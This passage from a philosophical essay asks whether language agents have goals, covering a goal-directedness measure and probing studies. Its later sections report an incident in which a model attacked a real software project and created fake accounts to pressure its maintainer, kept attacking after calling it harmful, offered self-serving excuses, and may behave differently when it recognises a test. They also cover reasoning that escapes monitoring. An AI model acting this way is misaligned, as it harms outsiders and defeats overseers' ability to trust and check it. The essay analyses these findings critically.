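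This grounds some words much better than others. The villager's "party" stands for a gathering of simulated people who don't eat, so it seems doubtful that she wants a party in the ordinary sense. Commands and error messages also do little to connect the word "harm" with people being hurt. Most of that connection comes from people's own use of words, as it does when somebody who has never seen a uranium mine talks about uranium. Harnad's followers can fairly object that this speaker has at least had direct experience of rocks.

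### Nothing at stake

Barandiaran and Almendros object that language models are not alive. Their requirements for agency follow the tradition Jonas began, and they think models fall short in three ways. A model is not a product of its own activity, since companies build it, and what it writes does not directly affect it. It does not generate its own norms or goals. It also mostly does not initiate its interactions with its surroundings, because it waits for a prompt. They call it a "library-that-talks", whose tasks have the structure of purposes although it has no purposes itself.

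The loop around a language agent weakens two of these points. The villager's past actions produce her log, which affects what she does next, and she gets up each simulated morning without a user telling her to. The point about norms is harder to answer, because her goal came from a biography that a programmer wrote. The woman with the watering can also got her goal from somebody else, in a sentence, but she can refuse. She would weigh the request against other concerns that nobody gave her, such as her dinner and her back. If someone deleted the party from the villager's biography, nothing in the villager would notice or resist the change.

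A programmer could let an agent earn money online and switch it off when it could no longer pay for its computer. The agent would then have to keep acting to keep running, and it could monitor its balance and take on more work when the balance fell, which is close to what Di Paolo requires of a living cell. But its activity would not make or repair any of its parts. Barandiaran and Almendros could also object that the programmer had imposed the need to pay. It is unclear whether that matters, since natural selection also imposed hunger on the shrew.

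The life criterion seems to establish that a language model's goals, if it has any, are not its own in the way a shrew's are. It doesn't follow that the model has none. A torpedo's goal is not its own either, but the crew of the target ship still has to take that goal into account to avoid being hit.

### Scoring a mouse

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in crediting something with goals when doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. One starts with a possible goal, in the form of a score U for outcomes. One then imagines a series of agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence, from hopeless to perfect, and that behave as randomly as they can at each level of success. The measure is how much better the best-fitting of these imaginary agents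 predicts the real system than pure chance does:

MEG(U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here m is one of the imaginary agents, m(d | s) is the probability that it would make decision d in situation s, and n is the number of options. Σ sums over all the decisions, and E averages over what the real system does.

Suppose that a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary agent that fits best also goes towards it with a probability of 0.8, while chance gives 0.5 to each side. With natural logarithms,

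MEG = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score log 2, or about 0.69, and one that wandered at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would score 0.19, the same as one that went to it 80 per cent of the time, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident. Ten separate choices that each scored 0.19 would total 1.9, since more decisions provide more evidence.

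The formula does not refer to symbols, foresight or anything else inside the mouse. A pump that always switches on when the tank is low gets the highest possible score, so the formula measures goal-directed behaviour in the widest sense.

The measure also has Scheffler's problem with missing goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. Like the man groping for matches that are not there, a mouse might search every corner of a maze for cheese when there is none, and it would score zero for getting cheese.

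Another of their results bears on Richard Taylor's question about what a torpedo is aiming at. If a system can affect one outcome only through a second, and nothing else connects its decisions with the first, it scores at least as high for the second as for the first. For example, if the angle between a torpedo's heading and the noise determines whether it hits the ship, the torpedo scores at least as high for keeping the angle small as for hitting the ship. The measure can't show that the ship was the real goal, and Taylor would not have expected it to.

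If we measure a language model by the text it writes, we can always find a goal that it pursues perfectly, which is to write exactly what it wrote. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a model on its own output would not be very informative. We have to choose something outside the text, such as whether the party takes place, and a model could get a low score simply because nobody thought to measure what it was pursuing.

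### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises this dependence on the observer's choices, but its first examples do little to undermine the formula. In one, the mouse is next to a black hole and ends up in it whichever way it turns, so random behaviour looks the same as a perfect pursuit of black holes. The formula gives every such mouse a score of zero, which seems right.

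Deciding how finely to describe a goal is a more serious problem. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or not to be hungry. Each of these goals would lead it to behave differently in some situation, but there is always a further description that nobody has tested. Other agents add another difficulty. If one mouse sees another walk away from the smell of cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in the same way. A measure that treats everything around the mouse as a passive environment cannot represent this, and models that can represent it quickly become too large to compute.

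*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports a failed attempt to identify a system's goal by looking inside it. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no common trace.

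The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim. Sorting points into two groups is barely a goal, and the probe used only each network's fixed settings, not its activity while it ran. Bush and colleagues examined a network's activity as it played Sokoban and found plans in it that they could alter.

The argument also doesn't support the wider conclusion that goal-directedness is not objective. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but once somebody has chosen, there is a right answer. Similarly, it is a matter of fact whether assuming that a mouse wants cheese predicts its turns in a given maze better than chance. The argument does show that nobody can produce a complete list of a system's goals with each described at the one correct level of detail, which is also true of people.

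### A map with a blurred goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, navigate grids to reach a marked cell. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The square grids measured from 7 to 15 cells a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and number of walls, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

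On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's steps lay on a shortest route, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. It did no worse when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first.

In the most revealing test, there was a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wasted steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training to collect keys in games, and that this competed with the goal in its instructions. A highly practised rat behaves somewhat similarly when it keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

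They then trained a probe to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probe was right for roughly 70 to 76 per cent of squares. It nearly always marked the goal's square as the goal, but it tended to mark neighbouring squares too, and it often missed walls. The model's internal activity therefore represents roughly where the goal is.

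This blurred map may explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent would have been right on the map the probe recovered. Some of these matches must be chance, since a wrong step will sometimes happen to be right on an inaccurate map. Overall, the model's steps fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map (about 87 per cent against 83), so the recovered map is at best a rough copy of whatever the model was using.

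A second probe, used to test for plans, found a faint trace of one. From the model's activity after it had reasoned, the probe predicted the next step correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. From activity before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five steps correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

There is no good evidence that the model *uses* these representations. Arghal and colleagues replaced part of its activity with activity from a grid where the goal was elsewhere. Replacing one layer at a time had no effect at the places they had probed. The model's choice changed only when they replaced all the layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. A model could therefore represent where the goal is without using that information to choose. The goal also came from the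 instructions, so finding where the model represents the goal square is evidence of how it represents the task, but much weaker evidence of whether it has any goals beyond the one it was given.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking

To find out what someone is trying to do, people usually ask them. A language agent can answer, as Pask's language-oriented systems can, but the answer is useful only if it matches what the agent then does. An accident in July 2026 led to an unusually direct test of whether the two match.

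The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test computer was connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions in nine of 43 runs that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

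Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. Agents on long tasks work from a written summary of what they have done so far. Just before the attack, the researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model carry on or stopped it and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. One could do the same experiment on the villager's log, changing the beliefs and leaving the goal alone.

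With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds. But it attacked just as often as before, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also often attacked in conditions where they called the attack harmful when asked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

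The rats in the devaluation experiments combined two things they had learned and acted on the result. Mythos 5 had the information that the maintainer was real and could combine it with the principle that attacking real people is wrong, but it did so in its answers and not in its actions. Saying the right thing is a separate ability from acting on it. Luria's three-year-olds, who said "don't press" and squeezed harder, are perhaps the closest human parallel.

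This doesn't show that the model had no goal, since people who smoke can say that smoking is bad for them. The model's mistakes are some of the better evidence that it was pursuing one. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly bad reason, and every one supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They think this resembles motivated reasoning, with finishing the task as the probable motive. But training that rewarded finished tasks could also have taught the model to write such excuses without any motive, and the experiments don't distinguish between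 these explanations.

The replay was a simulation, and the models sometimes suspected it was one. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5, but they excluded GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, from the replay because it suspected a simulation too often.

Reading an agent's written reasoning may help where asking the agent does not. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this method is becoming less reliable, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the changes came faster than they expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which solved mathematics problems this way that would take strong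 competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

If a model can solve a mathematics problem that would take a student 40 minutes, without writing any intermediate steps in English, then it does a good deal of its thinking in some other medium, which might be more like a grammar or more like a map. This casts some doubt on the claim that a language agent's language of thought is English. The log would then be closer to the woman's calendar than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest. Solving a mathematics problem this way is not, however, evidence of a hidden goal.

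### Prediction, responsibility and moral status

An agent's past behaviour is enough to predict much of what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises in which they could attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none. These figures are more useful than the models' self-reports for deciding which model to trust with an internet connection. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their conduct, so a low figure may not hold outside tests. Evidence about represented outcomes would help, because an agent that acts for a result will change its behaviour when the route to that result changes, and its past behaviour may not reveal how. The life criterion adds almost nothing to prediction.

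Language matters most to the question of responsibility. If responsibility requires being able to consider reasons for and against what one is doing, rats are not responsible, but a language model at least looks like a candidate, since Mythos 5 could produce the decisive reason against its attack. We usually blame people more for doing what they know is wrong. But on Frankfurt's account, responsibility also depends on whether the agent cares which of its desires moves it, and nothing in the replay suggests that the model wanted its judgment to determine what it did. It looks more like what Frankfurt calls a wanton, an agent that lacks this concern, though a very articulate one. Even without settling whether the model is responsible, we can hold Anthropic to account for training it and AISI for running it with an open connection and the safeguards off.

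The criteria differ most in what they imply about moral status. Jonas's followers hold that nothing can be good or bad for a language model, and that a bacterium has more at stake than Mythos 5 does. But hardly anyone thinks boiling a bacterium wrongs it, so having something at stake does not seem to be enough for moral status, even if it is necessary. Having words is neither necessary nor enough, because a dog has a claim not to be kicked even though it can't speak, and a recording of a voice begging for mercy has no moral claims.

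If desires are enough, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think they may be, much depends on how little it takes to have one. Suppose a programmer adds "You desire that seven is a prime number" to the villager's biography and then runs a million copies of her. It is very hard to believe this would create a million small benefits. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the sentence is not a desire because it doesn't lead her to do anything. That seems right, but then the sentence about the party can count as a desire only because of what it makes her do, and a torpedo's setting also makes the torpedo do things. Somewhere between the torpedo and the dog, a goal starts to matter to whatever has it, and being able to write the goal down in English does not seem to make the difference.
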